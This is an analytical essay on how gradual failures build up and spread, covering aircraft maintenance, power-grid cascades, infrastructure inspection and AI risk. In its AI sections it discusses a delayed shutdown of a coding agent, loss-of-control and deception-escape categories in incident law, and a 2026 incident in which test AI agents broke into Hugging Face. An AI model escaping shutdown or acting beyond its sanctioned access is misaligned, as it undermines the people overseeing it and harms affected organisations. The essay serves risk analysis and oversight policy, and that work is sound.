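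In this simulation, three bad greasings in a row make the threads give way after 7,500 hours. In every other history, they last until the next check at 9,550 hours. The probability of a crash before the check is therefore 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If one bad greasing raises the chance that the next is also bad to 50 percent, the probability becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40. If the quality of the greasing and checking stayed the same but wear was checked every 5,000 hours, no history would include a crash before the check, since even a nut that was never greased would have only 0.090 inches of play by then.

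The method can take a lot of computation, since a simulation that splits in two at each of 20 greasings produces more than a million histories. Analysts can drop the least likely branches, but they may lose the rare combinations that cause catastrophes. They can also sample histories at random, which takes many runs if failures are rare. Either way, they need a reliable simulator. For the jackscrew, this mainly requires a wear rate. For an AI laboratory, it would require rates such as how quickly staff stop reading alerts or how much oversight they give up under pressure, and nobody has measured these well enough for a simulation.

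### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Hindsight makes drift look obvious. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a story had ended judged that ending more likely than people who did not. Accident investigators know the ending, so they may pick out the decisions that led to it and overlook similar decisions that did no harm.

The records of Flight 261 support this objection well. Alaska's 1996 greasing interval was shorter than the 3,600 hours the manufacturer then recommended. The NTSB accepted that greasings generally remained effective for the full eight months, since otherwise jackscrews across the airline's whole fleet would have worn too fast. After the crash, inspections across the United States found 22 aircraft with reportable jackscrew problems, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews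 more often than Alaska* (2000). These included six of Alaska's 34 aircraft but none of the 62 at US Airways, which had almost the same greasing interval. If all 96 aircraft had been equally likely to have a problem, the chance of all six being Alaska's would have been about 1 in 700. Something other than the greasing interval must have differed, and the quality of the greasing is an obvious candidate.

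One reply is that some of the warnings were written down before the crash, so they don't depend on the memory of people who knew about it. The manufacturer told operators in 1984 and again in 1991 to grease the part every 600 hours, and Alaska's maintenance department received the second letter. The instruction to replace the nut dates from 1997.

Engineers can also measure a safety margin without predicting an accident. In 1996, an engineer could have asked how many bad greasings in a row the jackscrew would survive before the next wear check. The NTSB describes a standard rule of this kind for well-understood types of damage. The rule allows two complete inspection cycles before the predicted failure, so that one missed inspection leaves another chance to find the damage. By that measure, US Airways may have had little margin on greasing too, but it would not have needed the margin if its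 mechanics greased the screws properly. Its clean record is therefore compatible with long intervals being dangerous.

These replies show that an analyst can find a thin safety margin in advance, but not how often thin margins lead to disaster. Estimating that would require records from many organisations, including those where margins shrank and no disaster followed. Precursor programmes, which score near misses as they occur, can supply some of these records.

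### Safeguards around AI systems

Researchers have started to apply STPA to AI. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, such as a needed command that nobody gives, or one that comes when it should not, at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time, and works out how each could happen. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that less structured methods can miss.

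*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to an AI coding agent that a company uses internally. The analysis treats a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself as controllers, and the engineer and the agent are also controlled. One of the unsafe actions it highlights concerns the safety team's command to shut down an agent. In two scenarios, system delays keep the command from reaching the agent in time to prevent a dangerous state. Like the wear check on Flight 261, the shutdown may work perfectly but would act too late. An analyst who tested only whether the command stops an agent would record it as reliable.

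Barrett and colleagues are more concerned with the slow erosion of safeguards. They describe how a company or a country may relax its safety rules after a period without accidents, even if it was just lucky. People may also come to depend on an AI system so heavily that they no longer want to switch it off, or an update may change the system while its operators still rely on their old understanding of it. Following Leveson, they recommend regular audits and formal reviews of every change, because these can reveal weakened controls before an accident does.

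They tried their framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and many of their general failure scenarios applied. This is weak support for the framework, since they wrote both the scenarios and the test case. They covered only a simple arrangement in which people control one system during normal operation, leaving out interacting agents and systems that improve themselves, and they did not compare STPA with other methods. Their work and the coding agent study identify ways control could fail, but estimating a risk would also require the probability of each failure, how quickly each barrier weakens and how often several fail together.

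*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, 2026) describes a process close to Rasmussen's drift. It argues that organisations give control away, "one delegation at a time", rather than having AI take it from them, until nobody is in a position to object. By its definition, an organisation has control only if someone in it can notice that something is badly wrong, object to a decision, halt the system and reverse course. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The paper offers no measurements, but a laboratory could keep a dated record of who holds each of these powers over each of its systems, much as Alaska's maintenance records date every change to its greasing interval.

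## How one failure spreads to others

When a transmission line in a power grid shuts down, its current moves to other lines, which then run closer to their limits and are more likely to shut down too. Engineers call this a cascade, a sequence in which each failure makes failures elsewhere more likely. The worn jackscrew on Flight 261, by contrast, had no effect on the jackscrews of other aircraft.

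### Counting the failures

The simplest model of a cascade, the branching process, counts failures and ignores where they happen. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, those cause more, and the cascade stops when a generation causes none. The model's main parameter is the propagation ratio m, the average number of further failures that one failure causes directly. One initial failure leads on average to m failures in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the average total is

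1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m),

which comes to 2 failures at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9.

Large cascades depend on m far more steeply than the average does. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation in transmission systems*, give a formula for the whole distribution, assuming that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution. For a cascade that starts with one failure, the probability of exactly r failures in all is

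P(r) = (rm)ʳ⁻¹ × exp(−rm) / r!

| Propagation ratio | Average total | 10 or more failures | 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | no finite average | 26% | 8.0% |

Raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the average cascade five times as large, but makes a cascade of 100 or more failures roughly a billion times as likely. Even at 0.9, more than half of all cascades end after one or two failures, so a short record of minor incidents would look reassuring. At m = 1, a large cascade is only about 2.8 times as likely as one twice its size. Above 1, some cascades continue until hardly anything is left to fail. In a very large system with m = 1.2, about 31 percent of single failures start such a cascade.

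A single-event model that tracks only the rate of initial failures would miss all of this, because m can rise while that rate stays just as low.

### Loads, thresholds and dependence

The branching process takes m as given, while load models derive it from how heavily a system is loaded. In the CASCADE model, which Dobson and his co-authors developed for power grids, every component starts with a random load. When one fails, it adds a fixed amount to the load of every other component, and any component pushed over its limit fails too.

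If 1,000 lines have loads spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent of capacity, and each failure adds 0.05 percentage points to every other line, then each failure overloads about 1 line in 2,000. That is 0.5 lines on average, so m is 0.5. If demand grows until the loads are spread between 50 and 100 percent, each failure overloads twice as many lines, and m is 1. No line has become weaker, but the average load has risen from 50 to 75 percent of capacity, and the chance of losing 100 lines has gone from negligible to 8 percent per initial failure. A steady increase in demand can therefore increase risk abruptly, as Dobson and colleagues also found in simulations of blackouts.

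CASCADE spreads the extra load evenly, but in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modeled load that moves along the network's routes. They measured a node's load by the number of shortest routes through it and gave each node a fixed margin above its normal load. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes and may overload other nodes. In networks where a few hubs carry most of the traffic, losing one hub could break up the network, while losing a randomly chosen node seldom caused much damage.

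Some failures spread by influence rather than load. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), Duncan Watts modelled networks in which each node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is 25 percent, a node with three neighbours fails after one of them does, but a node with ten fails only after three do. A tiny disturbance can therefore grow large only if enough of the nodes that can fail after a single neighbour does are connected to each other. Extra links can protect a network in this model, because each neighbour then has less influence. But Watts also found that a densely linked network may absorb almost every shock and then, very rarely, collapse nearly completely after one that looks no different from the rest.

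Sergey Buldyrev and co-authors studied pairs of networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications system that controls it, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). A node in their model fails if its partner in the other network fails, or if it loses contact with the largest connected part of its own network. In a single random network with an average of four links per node, the largest connected part shrinks smoothly as nodes are lost and disappears when about 75 percent are gone. If two such networks depend on each other, both collapse abruptly once one has lost about 39 percent of its nodes.

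### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004) traced the collapse to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | A tool that the regional coordinator uses to assess the grid stops giving reliable results |
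| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | The alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room fails |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and shuts down, at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:32 | A second does the same, at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third does the same, at 93% |
| 16:06 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line shuts down |
| 16:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

The operators did not realise for more than an hour that their alarms had stopped working. Each lost line pushed more current onto the others, as in the load models. But the first line was carrying less than half its rated load, so a model based on load alone would have classified it as safe. All three lines failed because trees had grown too close to them, which made the trees both a latent condition and a common cause.

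"Sudden" describes the last seven minutes well. More than 500 generating units shut down, most of them in those minutes, which is also when nearly all the affected customers lost power. But calling the whole failure sudden leaves out the afternoon, when the grid was losing both its lines and the means of detecting those losses. "Gradual" fits the afternoon and the years of tree growth before it, but wrongly suggests that the harm built up at a similar pace.

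The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2 percent of the 61,800 megawatts that eventually went off. A few minutes after the line failed, the cascade was moving too fast for operators to stop it by hand. Someone who had correctly estimated the chance of a blackout that day would still not have known that the opportunity to prevent it would last about two hours and then end suddenly.

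### Propagation in outage records

Because one blackout cannot show how cascades usually behave, Dobson and several co-authors used utilities' lists of line outages, which record the minute each outage began. They count an outage as the start of a new cascade if it began more than an hour after the previous one, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, an outage that began more than a minute after the previous one starts a new generation, because automatic equipment finishes its work within a minute. They estimate m by dividing the number of outages in generations after the first by the total number of outages.

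Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation in an Electric Power System*, applied this to about nine years of records from a grid with some 200 lines. Of 396 outages, 100 came after the first generation, which gives an m of about 0.25. They used a branching process to predict how often cascades of each size should occur, and the predictions were statistically consistent with the record. However, they had to leave out some 260 outages from two days because the times weren't recorded, so the test may have missed the worst cascades.

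Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power transmission systems*, studied a larger record of 8,864 outages over ten years and found that m increased as cascades progressed. It was 0.18 for the initial outages, then 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 for the next three generations, and it levelled off at about 0.75. The overall average was 0.29.

Using the average, a constant 0.29, would barely change the expected size of a cascade. One initial outage leads to 1.41 outages in all with the constant and 1.38 with the rising values. But the constant greatly underestimates long cascades. From the 6,254 initial outages in this record, it predicts 0.03 outages ten generations later, while the rising values predict 27 and the record contains 31. The distribution that Dobson and Carreras predicted from the rising values matched the observed cascade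 sizes well. They had estimated those values from the same outages, however, so the match supports the form of the model but doesn't test a forecast.

Leaving out propagation would be a serious error. In *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017), 0.2 percent of initial events involved more than five line outages, but 2.7 percent of cascades reached that size by the time they ended.

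The rise in m may occur because each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Frailty could produce the same pattern, since cascades that reach a late generation will mostly have started on bad days. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, Dobson (2018) separated cascades during storms from those in other conditions. The chance that a cascade lasts ten generations or more was 3.7 percent in storms and 0.4 percent otherwise, so conditions clearly matter. But the chance of continuing still rose from one generation to the next within both groups, so the difference between storms and other conditions cannot fully explain the pattern.

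If a storm knocks down two lines ten minutes apart, the second outage also counts as propagation here, even if the first had no effect on it. The estimates therefore combine true cascades with common-cause failures. They also include some coincidence, though not much. When Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages*, 2015) gave the outages in a 14-year record random start times, the estimate of m fell from 0.28 to 0.08.

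These records contain too few cascades to estimate the chance of a blackout on the scale of 2003. Dobson calculates that it takes about 1,000 cascades to estimate the chance of one lasting ten generations to within a factor of 1.5, and collapses that shut down hundreds of generators are far rarer. The 2004 paper argued from the sizes of North American blackouts that the grid runs close to m = 1. That seems hard to reconcile with averages of 0.25 to 0.29, but the rise in m during a cascade partly explains the difference.

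### Maps that mislead

Unlike branching processes, network models predict where the next failure will happen, but many of them get it wrong for power grids. In the 14-year record, the next outages were on the same line in 23 percent of cases and on a neighbouring line in 17 percent. In the other 60 percent they were further away, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. Models in which failure passes only between neighbours cannot reproduce this, because current redistributes across the whole grid. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015) instead uses a network that links lines whose outages tend to follow one another.

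Other comparisons reached similar conclusions. In 2010, Paul Hines and co-authors found that models based only on a grid's layout can be misleading about its vulnerability. In 2017, Mert Korkali and co-authors compared a model like Buldyrev's with more realistic ones, in which the communications system helps to control the grid during a cascade. Closer coupling between the two systems made blackouts worse in the abstract model but reduced them in most of the realistic ones.

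Adding physical detail to a model helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will match real failures. Dobson and colleagues compared their 14-year record with OPA, a simulation that calculates how current flows. OPA reproduced the long jumps between outages but produced too few short ones, possibly because it leaves out faults in the equipment that protects nearby lines.

### Errors among AI agents

AI agents that work in groups read each other's messages, so one agent's mistake can become another's premise, much as an agent's earlier mistakes can affect its own later steps. In Xie, Zhu and colleagues' *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an agent that has adopted an error passes it to each of its readers with probability β in every round, and drops it with probability δ. The error should grow at first if

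βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the layout multiplies messages over many rounds. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone reads everyone, 2 if four workers exchange messages with one hub, and 0 in a one-way chain.

Researchers estimated β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and tracking its spread for five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout.

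| Layout | β | δ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

With four readers each, agents in the last layout would at first pass the codeword to about 1.5 others per round, compared with 0.28 further outages per line outage in the power grid. But an agent can repeat a codeword without believing anything false and has no reason to correct it, so the tiny values of δ show little about how well agents recover from errors. The growth criterion can also miss wide spread, as in the chain, where ρ is zero and the criterion predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached nearly every agent by moving down the chain once.

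Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. They used six popular frameworks for running agents in groups of three or four. The notice reached every agent in five frameworks and 89 percent on average in the sixth, even though some groups included a reviewer. How far an error spreads seems to depend heavily on how it is introduced. They had placed the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When they instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it usually corrupted the final result in less than 12 percent of runs, although in one framework the figure was 47 percent on multi-step calculations.

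How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a hub, an error that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 10 percent of agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other.

More links between agents generally help errors spread. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly. The experimenters made one agent give a wrong answer and counted how often the group's final answer became wrong too. This happened most often when all agents could read each other, and arranging them in a chain reduced the effect by up to 19 percent. But links also carry useful information, which is lost when they are removed. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines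 when a layout can be reliable in normal work and still keep errors below the critical point. This depends partly on how much agents send, because if the total each can send is fixed, adding a link reduces what its other links carry.

These groups had at most a handful of agents. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents, each deciding whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. They measured a single agent's response by asking the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. Calculations based on these responses closely predicted the cascades in the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach at least half of the network.

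Their results support part of Watts's model. On a sparse network, only one of the four posts spread in a sudden jump, from about 1.6 percent of agents to 73 percent. It was also the only post that agents often shared after just one of their contacts had. With one sharer among three contacts, an agent shared it 82 percent of the time, and the other posts at most 23 percent. But the agents had no fixed threshold for the fraction of contacts who had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, an agent shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the fraction of sharers were wrong, and more so when some agents had far more contacts than others.

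The accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. They also all ran on the same small model, with instructions to maximise engagement. Deployed agents see long, varied messages and can check some claims themselves.

### Many copies of one model

Errors can also appear in many AI systems at once without passing between them. If thousands of companies use the same model, all their systems have its flaws and can fail for the same reason.

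Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1 percent chance of mishandling a certain kind of request. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail, and almost never more than 30. If they are copies that all respond the same way to the same request, there is a 99 percent chance that none fails and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of failures is 10 in both cases, as it is for the branching process with m = 0.9. Someone who knew only the average could not tell the three cases apart, though only the branching process leaves time to intervene between failures.

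Real copies lie between the two extremes, because they receive different instructions and their answers vary at random. Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and co-authors compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If errors were random, two wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were exam-style questions, so the result shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, but not how often they would cause serious harm together.

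Shared flaws can also make cascades worse, because agents that miss the same errors will probably pass on more of them (a higher β) and correct fewer (a lower δ). Jackson and colleagues cite Bayesian networks as a way to represent such dependencies, which some simpler models of cyber risk leave out.

For AI, researchers have measured how readily agents in small groups pass on a codeword or a planted error, how one model responds to its contacts, and how often models give the same wrong answers. Recovery is less well understood, though *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracks whether later agents in a chain correct, weaken or amplify a false claim. Anyone modelling a cascade across an economy would still have to assume which companies' agents rely on each other, whether m rises as errors accumulate, and how often many copies meet the same trigger at once. Dobson's estimates depend on the timed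 reports of line outages that US grid operators must file. Companies that run AI agents keep no comparable shared record of errors that pass from one company's systems to another's.

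## Catching and reversing a failure while it develops

A failure that develops gradually can give people time to stop it, just as a water main that leaks for years before bursting gives its owner time to repair it. A single-event model leaves this period out, so it can overstate the risk of any failure that people can interrupt. The size of the error depends on how early someone notices the damage and whether anyone can still reverse it.

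### How often to inspect

Damage usually exists for a while before anyone can detect it. Maintenance engineers therefore measure the time available for action from when damage becomes detectable until failure. They call this the P–F interval, short for "potential failure to functional failure".

Suppose the girder crack takes ten years to grow from 9 to 30 millimetres under Paris's law. It grows slowly at first, taking 6.5 years to reach 18 millimetres. If an inspector's equipment can't find cracks smaller than that, the P–F interval is the remaining 3.5 years. Equipment that finds cracks at 12 millimetres would double the interval to 7 years. With the original equipment, traffic that puts 10 percent more stress on the girder would shorten the interval from 3.5 years to 2.6.

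Suppose also that inspectors miss one in five detectable cracks, independently at each visit, and that a crew immediately repairs every crack the inspectors find. With a P–F interval of 3.5 years, the chance of catching a crack depends on the schedule as follows.

| Time between inspections | Cracks found before the girder breaks |
|---|---|
| 7 years | 40% |
| 3.5 years | 80% |
| 1.75 years | 96% |
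| 1 year | 99.5% |

On the seven-year schedule, half of all cracks become detectable and break the girder between two visits, so better inspectors could not raise the figure above 50 percent. The high figures at the bottom do not apply to a crack the equipment cannot reach, because inspectors will miss it every time.

Repairs also take time. If the road agency needs a year to find the money and close the bridge, an inspection is useful only in the first 2.5 years of the interval, and inspecting every 3.5 years saves 57 percent of the girders instead of 80 percent.

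Planning around an average interval is risky too. In the three-stage model, a badly leaking main lasts ten years on average, but because mains burst at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, some burst much sooner. An inspector who never overlooked a leak would find only 63 percent of these mains in time by visiting once a decade, and 95 percent by visiting every year. If every such main lasted exactly ten years, one visit a decade would be enough to find them all.

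### Adding repair to the three stages

Without repair, the three-stage main bursts after 30 years on average. Suppose crews restore seeping mains to watertight and badly leaking mains to seeping, each at a rate of 0.3 a year. A town would achieve roughly this rate by inspecting every six or seven years and repairing at once, since the average wait for the next visit is half the time between visits.

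Write λ for the rate of worsening, μ for the rate of repair and m_k for the average time from first entering stage k to first reaching the next one. In either damaged stage, repair is three times as likely as further decay, so a main goes back three times on average before it goes forward. After each setback it has to work its way through the previous stage again. This gives

m_k = 1/λ + (μ/λ) × m_{k−1}.

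- watertight: 10 years
- seeping: 10 + (3 × 10) = 40 years
- leaking badly: 10 + (3 × 40) = 130 years

With repair, the total is 180 years, six times as long as without it. Most of the gain comes in the last stage, because a main close to bursting may return all the way to watertight before it next comes close to bursting.

This gain depends on crews being able to repair both seeping and badly leaking mains. If they can repair only the bad leaks because nobody can hear a main seeping, or only the seeping mains because badly leaking ones are past saving, the mean falls to 60 years.

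| Repairs | Mean time to a burst | Burst by year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 57.7% |
| Seeping mains only, at 0.3 a year | 60 years | 31.0% |
| Badly leaking mains only, at 0.3 a year | 60 years | 31.0% |
| Both, at 0.15 a year | 82.5 years | 25.5% |
| Both, at 0.3 a year | 180 years | 13.2% |

Averages can also hide a group that gets no repairs. Suppose a tenth of the mains run under buildings, where no crew can reach them, while the others get both kinds of repair. The mean time to a burst across all mains drops only from 180 to 165 years, but the unreachable tenth produces about a third of the bursts in the first 30 years.

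Mains with full repair have a 13 percent chance of a burst by year 30. A constant-rate model with a mean time to burst of 30 years gives 63 percent, nearly five times as high, because its rate comes from mains that nobody repaired. A constant rate can still fit repaired mains well, since their hazard rate rises to about 0.57 percent a year within two decades and then stays there. A constant-rate model with a mean of 180 years gives 15 percent by year 30.

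That rate stays steady only while the town keeps its crews. Once the rate has settled, about 23 percent of the surviving mains are seeping at any time and 6 percent are leaking badly. If the town then disbands its crews, the chance that a surviving main bursts within ten years rises from 5.6 to 15 percent. Decades of steady records would contain no sign of this increase.

### Ten AI incidents and eight criteria

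New AI laws rely on developers to report incidents to the authorities. A report can help interrupt a failure only if the rules require it while there is still time to act. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether such rules identify the incidents they should. They designed their own eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents.

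An assessor works through the criteria in order, first checking whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident falls in an excluded field, such as military use. Under the third criterion, the assessor must escalate immediately, even before any harm is known, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen a model's weights, or if the developer has lost control of the model. The fourth is used to group incidents that share a root cause. The rest cover the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, irreversible effects in other countries, and near misses. The possible results are "escalate", "alert" (sharing information or offering support) and "discard".

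| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users create sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written false news | Escalate |
| A network of websites plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposes its database | Alert |
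| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Reported AI target selection by the Israeli military | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a violent user | Discard |

The criteria worked best for severe incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. They were much harder to apply to the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale. A rule applied to one image at a time would never trigger escalation. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases by treating many small events as one incident.

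However, their scores do not quite support this. Escalating on severity requires a score of at least 4, but Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. Elsewhere they put the deepfakes at 4 or 5 in total. So assessors had to apply the framework somewhat generously to catch accumulated harm, even though it was built to do so, partly because its scale has no good descriptions for distress or loss of dignity.

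The exercise can't show how often the criteria would miss something, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, without an independent list of which incidents deserved an international response. The team also considered using the delay before detection as a criterion, but rejected it because the delay is a property of the monitoring, not of the incident. Leaving it out is reasonable for ranking incidents by importance, but the delay determines how much of the P–F interval is left when the report arrives.

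### What the laws require

Gomez and colleagues criticize existing laws for judging incidents only one by one, and for applying rules made for events to standing conditions, meaning continuing, widespread harms with no clear start, end or single incident. Both criticisms bear directly on gradual failure. They are based on a reading of the laws, not on the ten incidents, which the team used only to test its own criteria.

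The EU's AI Act supports the first criticism, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring and lending. Providers must report a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that has led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report therefore begins only after harm has occurred. For infrastructure, it begins only once the disruption can't be reversed, although the draft asks for an initial report if nobody yet knows whether it can be.

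The Act also defines a "widespread infringement", which can consist of breaches with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. But the Commission interprets the Act as requiring a report only if the infringement is also a serious incident, so a collection of minor breaches does not have to be reported.

However, some of the Commission's examples of serious incidents are patterns across many cases. One is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, which a single rejected application would seldom reveal. The draft also lists a significant drop in accuracy, the kind of decay Kopanitsa measured in hospitals, as a possible incident or malfunction. But a provider would have to report such a drop only after it had led to serious harm. The Act can therefore cover some accumulated harms, especially large-scale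 violations of rights by one system.

California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most powerful models, fits the criticism more closely. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a "single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Ten related incidents with ten victims each would not count. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

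- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

Only the last kind of incident must be reported before anyone has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues write that the theft of weights also counts if it damages property, but that wording comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. Under the reporting duty, theft counts only if it causes death or injury. In another respect, their account makes the law sound weaker than it is. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply only to the second kind of incident, and one injury is enough for the first and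 third.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. But they use the same single-incident definition of catastrophe and don't cover harm to the public from ordinary use.

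EU financial law already has a rule for grouping smaller incidents. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires banks and other firms to report major computer incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets out the details, requires a firm to treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major one. Firms must check for such groups every month, though the smallest firms are exempt.

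Suppose that the same fault interrupts a bank's payment service three times in four months, each time affecting a different 4 percent of the service's clients and costing €40,000. If the service is critical, an incident is major if it affects more than 10 percent of clients and costs more than €100,000. No single interruption reaches either threshold, but together the three affect 12 percent of clients and cost €120,000, so as a group they count as a major incident.

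Gomez and colleagues are therefore right that DORA requires firms to group recurring incidents. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces almost the same rule from EU cybersecurity law for sectors outside banking. But each firm looks only at its own incidents, and the same AI flaw may appear in products from several companies, none of which has enough cases to notice it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the research by Gomez and Machado, adds that intelligence services and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

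### Harm without an incident

A rule for grouping incidents doesn't help with ongoing conditions, which don't consist of separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to disempower the user, which roughly means weakening the person's own judgement or control, but the proportion grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

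Neither figure counts people whom a chatbot has harmed. Any group of several hundred million people includes many with serious mental illness, and some of them will show signs of it in conversation. The Commission's draft treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Gomez and colleagues found it impossible to tell whether single conversations with a chatbot meet this test.

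Incident reporting does not suit an ongoing harm, because regulators would either receive constant alarms or never hear about it. Gomez and colleagues instead propose tolerance-based monitoring, an approach from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they compare their losses with the usual level and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and then set tolerances. At present, they publish only occasional measurements and define what they measure differently.

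Choosing a baseline is hard because moving and fixed baselines both have drawbacks. Suppose a harm becomes 2 percent more common each month, and an alarm triggers when it is more than 10 percent above the baseline. If the baseline is the average of the previous three months, the harm is always about 4 percent above it and never triggers the alarm, even though it doubles in three years. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would trigger after five months. But the alarm wouldn't flag whatever level of harm already existed when the baseline was set, and the baseline would need revision whenever the product or its users changed.

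Monitoring a rate can also miss growth in the total. If the share of affected users stays at 0.07 percent while the number of users doubles, twice as many people are affected but the rate triggers no alert. False alarms are also possible, because developers find such cases with automated classifiers that make mistakes. If the share of users wrongly flagged rises from 0.01 to 0.02 percent after an update, the measured rate rises from 0.08 to 0.09 percent, which would exceed a 10 percent tolerance without any change in the harm.

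Developers hold most of the data and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report what they see. Without common rules, each company would in effect choose its own baseline. Even with common rules, too few incidents have been recorded to establish a normal level, so regulators would have to collect data for some time before an alarm could be useful.

### The Hugging Face breach

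In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and in press coverage of the investigations show how long it took to discover the break-in.

| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
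| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports | 46 |

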